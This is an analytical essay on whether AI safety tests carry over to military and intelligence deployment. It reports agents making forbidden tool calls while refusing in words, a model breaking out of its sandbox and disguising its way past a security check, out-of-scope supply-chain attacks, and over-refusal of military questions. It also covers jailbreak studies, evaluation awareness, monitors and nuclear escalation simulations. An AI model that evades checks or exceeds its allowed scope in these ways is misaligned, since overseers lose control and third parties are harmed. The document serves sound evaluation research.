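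A pass in the test must also mean a pass in use. To support this, testers could give the tested system the same tools and permissions as the deployed one and ask experienced officers to mark a sample of real outputs. Automated graders need checking too. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) explains that a grader can become unreliable even when the prompts stay the same, because a new system may write in a style the grader favours. Testers could check for this by comparing the grader's marks with expert marks on the new system's outputs. They could also plant known failures and count how many the grader catches.

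Independence is easier to defend when each trial is a whole task in a freshly reset environment. A run of 10,000 clean tasks would bound the failure rate per task at 0.03%, with no assumption about the steps within each task. Such trials are expensive, though, and 300 clean ones would lower the bound only to 1%. If some doubt about independence remains, testers can include it in the calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) does this for software that has shown no failures.

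Evaluation awareness can undermine this reasoning. If a model can tell a test from real use, every input in P looks like a test and no input in Q does, so P gives no weight to anything in Q and the bound returns to 100%. Testers would need evidence that the model cannot tell the difference, or that it behaves the same way in monitored use as in the test.

Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody is choosing inputs to make the system fail. An enemy who plants false documents breaks this assumption, and a value of B taken from last month's logs does not limit how many of those documents the agent will read this month.

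## Do chat safety results carry over to agents with tools?

Good results on chat safety tests do not put an upper limit on an agent's failure rate unless the model behaves similarly when it can use tools. Researchers have for some time had reason to doubt that it does. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an early experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which a web-browsing agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks after people reworded the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat. GPT-4o is now several generations old, but two studies from early 2026 measure the difference between chat and agent behavior more carefully, and newer evidence covers agents that run for hours or days.

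### Refusing in words and acting through tools

Cartagena and Teixeira looked for cases where a model refuses a request in its reply but tries to carry it out through a tool. They put six models into simulated workplaces in six fields, including finance, law and software operations. Each workplace had four or five mock tools, such as a database query, and some planted personal data. In each workplace, seven requests asked for something the model should not fetch. Five used jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round refusal training, and two asked directly. With repetitions and changes of wording, the experiment produced 17,420 usable interactions, of which 13,533 involved forbidden requests and the rest were harmless controls.

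The researchers scored the tool calls and the text of each interaction separately. The tool calls were safe if the model attempted no forbidden call, even one the software would have blocked. The text was safe if the final reply refused and revealed none of the planted data. The GAP rate is the share of interactions that were safe in text but not in tool calls. A rate of zero does not by itself show that a model is safe, because a model that never refuses also scores zero.

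Every request ran under three system prompts that differed only in their last few sentences. The neutral prompt had no added instructions. The safety-focused prompt told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling a tool, and to explain a refusal rather than proceed. The tool-encouraging prompt told it to always call every relevant tool before responding.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, safety-focused | No forbidden call, tool-encouraging | GAP rate, safety-focused |
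|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 4% |

The safety-focused prompt helped every model, but all six still had cases in which they refused in words and attempted the forbidden call. There were 219 such cases, about 5% of the forbidden requests under that prompt. A few may be less alarming because the tool calls come before the final reply, so a model might fetch the data, see what it was, and then decline to pass it on. In a real system, though, the query would already have gone through.

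Nearly half of the 219 cases came from the legal workplace, even though models attempted fewer forbidden calls there than in most other workplaces. Language about privilege and confidentiality seems to have prompted refusals without stopping the calls. Intelligence work often uses similar language, but the study did not include an intelligence workplace.

The paper's most dramatic figure is for GPT-5.2 under the prompt that encouraged tool use. The model refused in text 266 times, and in 211 of those cases (79.3%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. The paper's discussion presents this as a result "under adversarial conditions", but the figure covers one model under one of the three prompts. That prompt also told models to call tools before responding, so a model that obeyed and then refused counted as a failure. Under the same prompt, the rate was 7.2% for Claude and 34.3% to 53.2% for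 the other four models. Under the safety-focused prompt, it ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

Claude's chat safety appears to carry over to tool use, but Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that its lead over the other models mostly reflects tool avoidance. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of interactions. Among interactions with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. That comparison somewhat understates Claude's safety, because not calling the tool was often the right response and those successes are left out. Still, an analyst agent that avoids its databases is of little use, and an intelligence service would soon rewrite the prompt to make it use them.

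The wording of that prompt would matter a lot. GPT-5.2 went from 73% to 16% when only the closing sentences changed. DeepSeek did better when the prompt encouraged tool use because it then made fewer calls of every kind, which the researchers could not explain. A rival state that doesn't know the agent's system prompt can't tell which column of the table is closest to the real system.

Scoring errors are too small to explain these results. Fixed rules decided which tool calls were forbidden, and they wrongly flagged 3.8% of the harmless control interactions. Correcting for this would raise the safe rates of five models by less than five points and DeepSeek's by at most 14. A program that looked for refusal phrases scored the text, and it agreed with GPT-5.2, acting as judge, 97.1% of the time. GPT-5.2 was an awkward choice of judge because it was also one of the models under test. But in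 nearly all the disagreements the program had missed a refusal, so the count of 219 is more likely too low than too high.

In a third of the runs, software blocked the forbidden calls. Under the neutral prompt, this cut leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers detected no drop in attempts, but could have missed one smaller than about 10 points. In one of these runs, Claude correctly recognized in its written reasoning that a request was an attempt to manipulate it, but went ahead on the grounds that the tools had their own access controls. It tried to read four secret credentials, and the software stopped it. If an operator had removed the block, as the intelligence service in the analyst example removed its classifiers, Claude would have obtained all four.

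### The same prompts with and without working tools

The models in *Mind the GAP* had tools in every run, so the study can't show how much access to tools changed their behavior. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) ran each prompt with and without tools in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*.

In a simulated bank, the model's instructions cap each transfer at $1,000 and forbid splitting a larger sum to get under the cap. Some prompts are plain requests for a transfer. Others call it an internal adjustment, hide the amount in arithmetic, claim administrative authority, or describe an emergency. Each model received every prompt once with no tools, once with a transfer tool that recorded violations but let them through, and once with a tool that blocked them. With two models and 50 prompts of each of the five kinds, there were 1,500 runs.

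Yu and colleagues measure three risks. Speech risk is unsafe advice in text. Attempt risk is how often the model makes a forbidden call that the software blocks. Effect risk is how often a forbidden transfer goes through. An auditor who checks only the bank's books would see only effect risk.

Meta's Llama 3.1 gave no unsafe advice without tools, but with tools it broke the rules on 63% of plain requests, 82% of requests with arithmetic, and 85% of requests that called the transfer an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B, a much smaller open model, broke them on 76% of requests of that last kind. In the paper's example, the model refused in chat to move $2,000 because the sum was over the limit, but with the permissive tool it made two transfers of $1,000.

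The abstract claims that both models complied perfectly without tools, but the results section contradicts this for Mistral. Without tools, Mistral's text broke the rules on 18% of the emergency prompts, the same rate as with tools. On plain requests, it had no violations in either setting.

The paper also emphasizes that "operational" violations rose from zero in chat to as much as 85% with tools. The chat figure had to be zero, because a model without a transfer tool cannot make a transfer. Comparing unsafe advice in chat with attempted actions with tools is fairer, and by that comparison Llama still went from 0% to 82% on the arithmetic prompts.

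On those prompts, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer 82% of the time with the blocking tool but completed one only 41% of the time with the permissive tool. The permissive tool blocked nothing, so blocking can't explain the lower rate, though Yu and colleagues take the difference as evidence that guardrails hide persistent attempts. Their advice to count attempts is still sound, because a block can fail or an operator can switch it off.

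Yu and colleagues describe their prompts as stress tests and say that the violation rates are higher than in everyday use. They tested one task on two open models that are well behind the current frontier. A $1,000 cap is also an unusually clear rule, whereas an intelligence agent would have to make judgments such as whether a report is relevant enough to justify opening a file on a named person. The experiment is good evidence that access to tools can change a model's behaviour, but its percentages don't show how often that agent would fail.

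### Runs that last for hours or days

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed incidents that researchers had not set out to provoke. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use by staff, the model behaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not caught. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit a technical barrier, but this one often kept trying.

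In one case, the model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, while the benchmark's instructions said to publish them on a public website. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the results. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen the idea and later used it.

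In another case, the model was supposed to solve a problem, noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions, and tried to retrieve them. When a security check stopped it, it disguised its next attempt to get past the check. It said openly what it was doing, both in comments to the user and in its reasoning.

OpenAI's explanation is that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. Small error rates also add up over a long run, but that is a different problem from these incidents. The model needed an hour to get out of its sandbox, so a half-hour test would have recorded no escape. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, which a test of single replies cannot detect.

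OpenAI paused access to the model. It built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to retain its instructions, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI assessed its own work and gave no failure rates. Without the total number of runs, outsiders cannot tell whether the incidents were common or rare.

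According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it allowed wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent. The most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. Anthropic acknowledged that long runs on a network were hard to test in such a short time.

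Agent runs can now last longer than such a review. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network and gave OpenAI models the goal of taking control of part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took a median of 42.6 hours without human help. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours. A tester with 24 hours could not watch a typical GPT-6 Astra run to the end, or repeat it hundreds of times to estimate a failure rate.

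### Can training on actions close the difference?

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models refuse in text but still act because safety training has mostly rewarded safe text. Tool choice may depend on a partly separate process inside the model, which this training affected less. They present this as a hypothesis, since they observed only behaviour. If it is right, training on actions should narrow the difference between what models say and do, and the results with the permissive bank tool or an older GPT model would soon be out of date.

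The best evidence on this question is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report. During training, OpenAI taught Astra to take care with consequential actions and penalised cheating and unauthorised actions. It then compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that scored what the models did. Lower scores are better.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
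|---|---|---|
| Unwanted outcomes in simulated office work, such as unauthorised payments | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Attempts to get round a warning in the work environment | 64% | 19% |
| Attempts to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Substantial attacks on a planted shortcut in very hard hacking exercises | 55.4% | 0% |

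OpenAI designed the tests of warnings and of the automated reviewer after Astra had finished training, so the model could not have trained on them. The tests left out the company's system-level safeguards, so they are more relevant to an operator who runs the model without them. The results are a large improvement in one generation and weaken any claim that agents must be less safe than chatbots.

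Astra also matched or beat Sol on OpenAI's chat safety tests, so the chat and agent rankings agree, but this is only one pair of models from one company. The improvement came from training and testing on actions, and nobody could have worked out from the chat scores alone that one model ignored warnings 64% of the time and the other 19%.

OpenAI cautions that the planted shortcuts involved two services in unusually difficult exercises, and that finding no attacks there "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary".

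OpenAI also simulated Astra's use on more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. The graders based these flags on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. According to the same system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in that reasoning. Some of the drop could therefore come from Astra writing down less of this information, and OpenAI's published figures do not show how much. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software-security company Socket, adds that flags for credential searches became more frequent.

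### An independent test with the opposite ranking

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after Astra's release, AISI published a test of whether models stay within the defined scope of simulated hacking exercises, and Astra did much worse than Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarises the result. Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, tampering with software outside the exercise that its targets depended on. Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers for the test.

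OpenAI's planted-shortcut test and AISI's simulation both used hard hacking tasks without cyber safeguards, yet they rank the two models in opposite orders. Training may have covered one kind of boundary better than the other, since OpenAI planted its temptations in the systems running the exercise, while AISI's were on a simulated internet. Skill could also contribute, because AISI's figures count completed attacks and a weaker model might try and fail. But AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities more often, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

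The scenario was artificial. According to Socket, AISI chose challenges on which earlier attempts had failed and made internet access seem incidentally available, and other AI models simulated the responses to every tool call. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, because Astra could have been more reckless or more careful than in real use if it noticed that the environment was not real. So 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would do this in an office or on a military network. But AISI judged from the transcripts and earlier incidents that the model could attempt such behaviour outside a simulation.

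Vague instructions could also be a cause. In an earlier AISI exercise, agents took out-of-scope actions in 10 of 122 runs, and OpenAI notes that nobody had explicitly told them how they could use the open internet. But clearer instructions don't fully solve the problem. In the September simulation, AISI tried stricter wording that confined the exercise to a list of local systems, and Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets.

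Such behaviour is common, although models differ. In July, AISI reported that every model it tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations at least sometimes, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Cheating here means taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach the task's goal, and Sol attempted it in 12.6% of tests. For its published capability results, AISI has people read the transcripts to check that cheating has not inflated the scores.

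The September result's relevance to a classified deployment depends on the safeguards there. OpenAI runs its own classifiers under its agreement with the Pentagon, so a test without them probably overstates the risk if the classifiers work as intended. The result is more relevant to a service that has obtained the weights and dropped the classifiers. AISI suggests that sandboxing and monitoring may be needed as well, though both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

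The approval step also needs scrutiny. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A state could truthfully declare that its agent asks for approval before acting even if a script, rather than an officer, answered the requests.

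## How do language models behave in military test scenarios?

Tests in simulated banks and offices apply civilian rules, but armed forces have their own. A soldier may lawfully kill only in some circumstances, and an assistant that refuses to discuss which ones is no use for planning operations. Researchers have therefore begun to write military tests, mostly simulated crises or exams on the rules.

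### An exam on military rules

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds an exam from three American sources. The Law of War limits whom forces may attack and how they may treat prisoners. The Rules of Engagement govern when and how troops may use force. For these, the exam uses a Marine Corps training text rather than the orders for a real operation. The Joint Ethics Regulation covers professional conduct, including the handling of generals' financial disclosures.

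The researchers picked out clauses that each contained a single requirement. They had Claude, GPT and Gemini models turn the exact wording of these clauses into multiple-choice questions with three options. Software removed near-duplicates, and people checked that the source text supported the marked answer and ruled out the others. This left 519 questions in 12 categories.

One question describes an attack on a significant target that will probably kill 15 civilians. The right answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive in relation to the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose this answer by recognising the rule, without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which is the hard part of the decision.

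Johns and colleagues say they tested 21 models, though they list average scores for only 20. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4%, and the small open model Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 81.1%. Guessing would give about 33%. Even the stronger models did worse on questions about the treatment of detainees and moral reasoning than on questions with a clear rule. None of the models is close to the current frontier.

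Refusals were rare. Qwen 3 Next 80B had the highest rate, at 1.7% (nine questions), and many models refused nothing. The refusals followed a pattern, with Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B declining questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of words such as "engage" and "hostile intent". The count is slightly too broad because it includes any answer other than A, B or C, even a badly formatted one.

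A civilian safety test would probably score such refusals as successes, so military rules add the most to testing here. The rest of the exam mainly shows that models know the rules, as a written driving test does. Johns and colleagues conclude that using general-purpose models for military decisions without extra controls is premature. That may well be right, but they gave no scores for military officers on the same questions and did not run the models through a civilian benchmark for comparison. They also removed violent content from the questions so that oversensitive filters would not cause refusals, which made the exam less violent than real military work. The models had no tools, so the exam tested only what they wrote.

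### Authorised secrecy, deception and force

Calibrating refusals is part of the larger problem of fitting AI models to military work. AI companies have often trained their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that military work routinely conflicts with all three aims. According to the paper, a model may have to withhold information from a user without clearance, help deceive an enemy, and support the use of force against a lawful target.

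The model must do these things when someone with the right authority orders them, and only then. That is harder to train than a general habit of honesty, because the same sentence can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it. CNAS also worries that behaviour could spread from authorised settings to others. For instance, an analyst agent that learns to hide facts from uncleared readers might begin to hide its own mistakes from its operators. A civilian honesty test would penalise the legitimate secrecy, while a test that rewarded secrecy might miss the concealed mistakes.

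CNAS also warns about unfamiliar situations, citing an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin in an obstacle course. The coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent did well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went to the right-hand end. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same actions, so no test under the training conditions could have told them apart. War creates many new situations through confusion, rapid change and enemy deception, and any of them could expose a difference between the goal a model learned and the one its developers intended. For example, a model trained for tactical success might have learned nothing about avoiding a wider war.

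The argument is sound, but it does not establish how often this happens. CNAS acknowledges that research on whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave is limited, and that misbehaviour has so far been more severe in experiments than in deployment. The most relevant experiments are the simulated crises.

### Simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each run an invented nation for 14 simulated days. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in three opening situations, and ran each simulation ten times. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which later rebuilt part of the experiment, reports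 that every model escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a game. The most aggressive model was the only one whose developer had not trained it on human ratings of its answers.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more detailed game. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in total.

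In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself. The table shows how often each model crossed each threshold.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
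| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons 17% of the time in games without a deadline and every time in games with one. Evaluators who ran only the games without a deadline would have underestimated how often it uses them. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular crisis scenarios, so differences between the scenarios may explain some of the change.

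The game's design also encouraged escalation. A side that escalated further than its opponent gained territory in proportion to the difference, and could win the game by gaining enough. The instructions described one leader as cautious but worried about looking weak, and the other as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Random accidents sometimes raised a nuclear action by one to three steps. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these accidents, and the 95% figure may also include accidental uses of tactical weapons.

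Payne responds to the worry about priming by pointing out that the three models behaved very differently when given the same roles. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but it does not show how many of the nuclear strikes would have happened under rules that did not reward escalation.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers. They let the AI players set their own goals and describe their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The analysts ran each version only a few times and say they cannot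 tell whether the goal, the free choice of moves or the model itself explains the difference from Payne's result. Military staff work towards objectives that others set, so the version with the explicit goal may be the most realistic of the three.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used short scenarios instead of games to get a much larger sample. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the country and wording to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, producing 380,560 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

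The models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (GLM, another Chinese model) of responses. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time. This is far below Payne's 64%, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Some of the gap comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. A 2% chance on each independent turn would add up to about 28% over a game. The rest presumably comes from differences in the rules, the roles and the pressure of an opponent.

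The models' answers varied even when the prompt was the same. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked twice could get a recommendation for conventional force and then one for a nuclear threat. The models also chose nuclear options 31% of the time on average when they advised North Korea, compared with 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because states have different doctrines and a good adviser would take them into account.

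These rates don't show whether the models are worse than people. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared simulated players with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, models can be more aggressive than the experts and make different choices when the scenario changes.

In a Taiwan exercise by the National Security Institute at George Mason University, described in *Artificial Instinct* (2024), the AI version of the US National Security Council was more cautious than the human one. China invaded Taiwan in the game against the AI council but backed down against the human council, which had sent more aggressive signals early in the crisis. One exercise is weak evidence, but it shows why a low escalation score should not automatically count as safe.

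### The objection from responsible use

Critics of this research think it makes military AI look more dangerous than it is. *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025) argues that several alarming studies used off-the-shelf models, without adjusting their configuration or training, in conditions too far from responsible military use. It warns that excessive caution could give less scrupulous competitors an advantage.

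The article relies on an experiment in which Elbaum and Panter ran the game by Rivera and colleagues with a single small model, Mistral 7B, and only the neutral opening situation. Under the default settings, the average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, from 1 to 0.01 reduced the score to 3.33. Asking the model to write down its thoughts on de-escalation before it acted reduced the score to 2.76, 57% below the default. This instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Nuclear actions fell from 0.08 per nation per game to zero.

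This is a serious objection to reading earlier escalation rates as predictions, but it is weaker as reassurance. Only ten games used the de-escalation prompt, and seeing no nuclear use in ten games is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 26%. Elbaum and Panter chose a small model with little safety training as a hard test, but better results on Mistral 7B do not guarantee the same on a frontier model that pursues its objectives more competently. They also note that their game cannot measure whether the nations achieved their objectives, so it could not have detected the kind of failure NSI saw over Taiwan.

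The Council on Foreign Relations expects custom systems with extra controls to do even better, but it gives no test results for one. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a carefully prepared exercise in which AI played the Russian side against human players from NATO countries, using a weighted model of Russian priorities and of the constraints on escalation. However, that exercise used AI as a simulated enemy, not as an adviser.

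Military use also does not always mean more safeguards. Claude Gov had weaker monitoring than the commercial product. CNAS reports that the Pentagon accepted in its January 2026 AI strategy that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A military customer can add a paragraph about de-escalation to a model's instructions, but it can also add a deadline, an order to win and permission to discuss weapons.

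### Which results hold up

The difference between test and deployment can therefore bias a result in either direction. A game that rewards escalation, or a list of options without the one a sensible adviser would choose, can overstate the danger. Jensen and colleagues tested for the second problem by adding "none of the above" to a sample of prompts. Models chose it in 19% of the escalation responses. Across all topics, models proposed 40 alternatives, only one of which had a nuclear element. But most of the alternatives were close to an option already on the list, so the missing options probably don't change the results much.

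Other features of these tests probably make them understate the danger. The models had no live data or real tools, and ARMOR left out violent content. Nobody was trying to deceive the models in the exam or the multiple-choice scenarios. The models may also have behaved better because they recognised the scenarios as tests, which is easy when the nations are invented and the options are numbered.

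Neither Payne's 95% nor Jensen and colleagues' 8% to 23% is a reliable estimate of what a military adviser would recommend. Comparisons within a study are more reliable, because the researchers kept most conditions the same and changed one or a few. Different models respond differently to identical crises, and the same model can go from restraint to nuclear threats when the country, the goal or the time limit changes. Elbaum and Panter's own result also shows this sensitivity, since 50 words were enough to cut the score by more than half. If their objection is right, a small change in the other direction could make a system more aggressive.

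Part of the inconsistency between runs comes from the temperature setting. Jensen and colleagues set it to 1, and Elbaum and Panter found that game scores varied less at lower settings. A military operator could also lower the temperature, but a model that gives the same answer every time may be giving the same bad answer. In the escalation scenarios, Gemini was the most consistent model and also recommended nuclear use most often.

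The most useful military test would specify the system prompt, objective, time limit and temperature, and repeat the scenarios with each one changed. Jensen and colleagues wrote all their prompts in English, but they cite work by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. An American evaluator who tests a Chinese model in English may misjudge how it advises officers in Chinese, and would not know whether it is more or less aggressive than the test suggests.

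## Should a certificate cover the weights or the whole system?

If fifty words in a prompt can cut an escalation score by more than half, a tester certifying a military model has to decide exactly what the certificate covers. In this section, a certificate is a signed statement that specific weights or a specific system passed particular tests. It can cover the weights, which are the same in every installation, or the deployed system that officers will use.

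### Two kinds of certificate

A certificate for weights identifies one file by its cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. Anyone who holds the file can recompute the hash and compare it with the certificate, without having to judge the model's behaviour. The certificate can last for years, because the file stays the same unless someone changes it. But it gives little information about how the model will behave when it has ten hours to work, access to a database and a secret prompt.

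A certificate for a system covers the whole deployment configuration. If testers ran the analyst agent exactly as the intelligence service runs it, their results would be much more relevant to real use. But the results would soon be out of date, because every new prompt, tool or data source creates a system that nobody has tested. Data is the hardest part to cover, because the agent reads new intercepts every night and a certificate that listed its documents would lapse every morning. The tester would have to certify kinds of document instead, and someone would have to decide whether intercepts from a new source are the same kind.

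Engineers in older fields usually assess the whole system. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" work on frontier models, which covers questions that don't depend on the application, such as whether a model could evade human control. A certificate for weights addresses upstream safety, while a rival state's worry about the analyst agent is mostly downstream.

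### One set of weights, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

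The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, which control how much reasoning the model does before it acts. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter, so the harness accounts for about 36 points. With reasoning switched off, the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%, respectively.

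OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once the software kept its reasoning after each move and summarised old moves instead of dropping them. OpenAI concluded that evaluations "rarely measure models in isolation". But its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the 99.9% to Astra. The technology news site TNW wrote in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many reports compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%.

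These game scores don't show whether Astra obeys instructions or respects limits, and a better scaffold does not necessarily make it more dangerous. ARC Prize points out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. The result matters most for tests that conclude a model lacks a dangerous ability. If testers find that a model can't break into a network, they may have shown only that it can't do so in their scaffold, and moving it to a better one would not change the hash of its weights.

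A scaffold could make an agent's conduct better or worse, and this effect needs separate tests. Better memory might help the analyst agent follow its orders through a long night, but a careless summary might leave out the order not to send mail.

### Retraining the certified file

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to fit the new examples, so if none of them contains a refusal, nothing in the process preserves the model's tendency to refuse. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the loss of refusals to damage to a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. This would also explain why researchers have been able to restore refusals afterwards.

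Further training can make a model less safe even when the new examples are harmless. In the experiments for *RefusalGuard* (2026), training two small models only on school maths problems made them substantially less safe, though training on harmful examples reduced safety more. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which training on one narrow task made models misbehave well outside it.

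The damage may not show up in an ordinary test. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined a version of Meta's Llama 2 that other developers had fine-tuned on medical text. It complied with none of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but with 31% under an automated attack that searches for wording to defeat refusals. The researchers then edited its weights to strengthen a pattern of internal activity that the original model used for refusing, and the figure fell to 4%. Repair without retraining may therefore be possible, although Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the repaired model has a new hash.

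Fine-tuning does not always weaken refusals. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 221 realistic questions, written by US Army veterans, that a model might wrongly consider unsafe. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b answered 3.0% of them, and so did a version tuned for military use by EdgeRunner AI, the researchers' employer, which builds military models. The company then altered the weights specifically to suppress refusals, and the share rose to 69.5%, while scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. FitzGerald and colleagues argue that closed military models should never refuse. An army that agrees with them will remove refusals on purpose, even if ordinary fine-tuning leaves them intact.

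If the Pentagon goes ahead with its plan to train models on classified data, the certificate for the original weights will not apply to the retrained copy. A verifying state will be able to tell from the hash that the weights changed, but not by how much, because changing a single digit alters the hash as thoroughly as a month of retraining. The service would have to repeat the original tests on the new copy, with attacks as well as plain requests.

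A hash check might not detect the retraining. *RefusalGuard* tested a common method called LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights that an operator can store in a separate file. The operator could load that file alongside the unchanged certified file, and the hash would still match. A certificate for weights therefore needs to cover every weight file the system loads.

### Changes that judges of output miss

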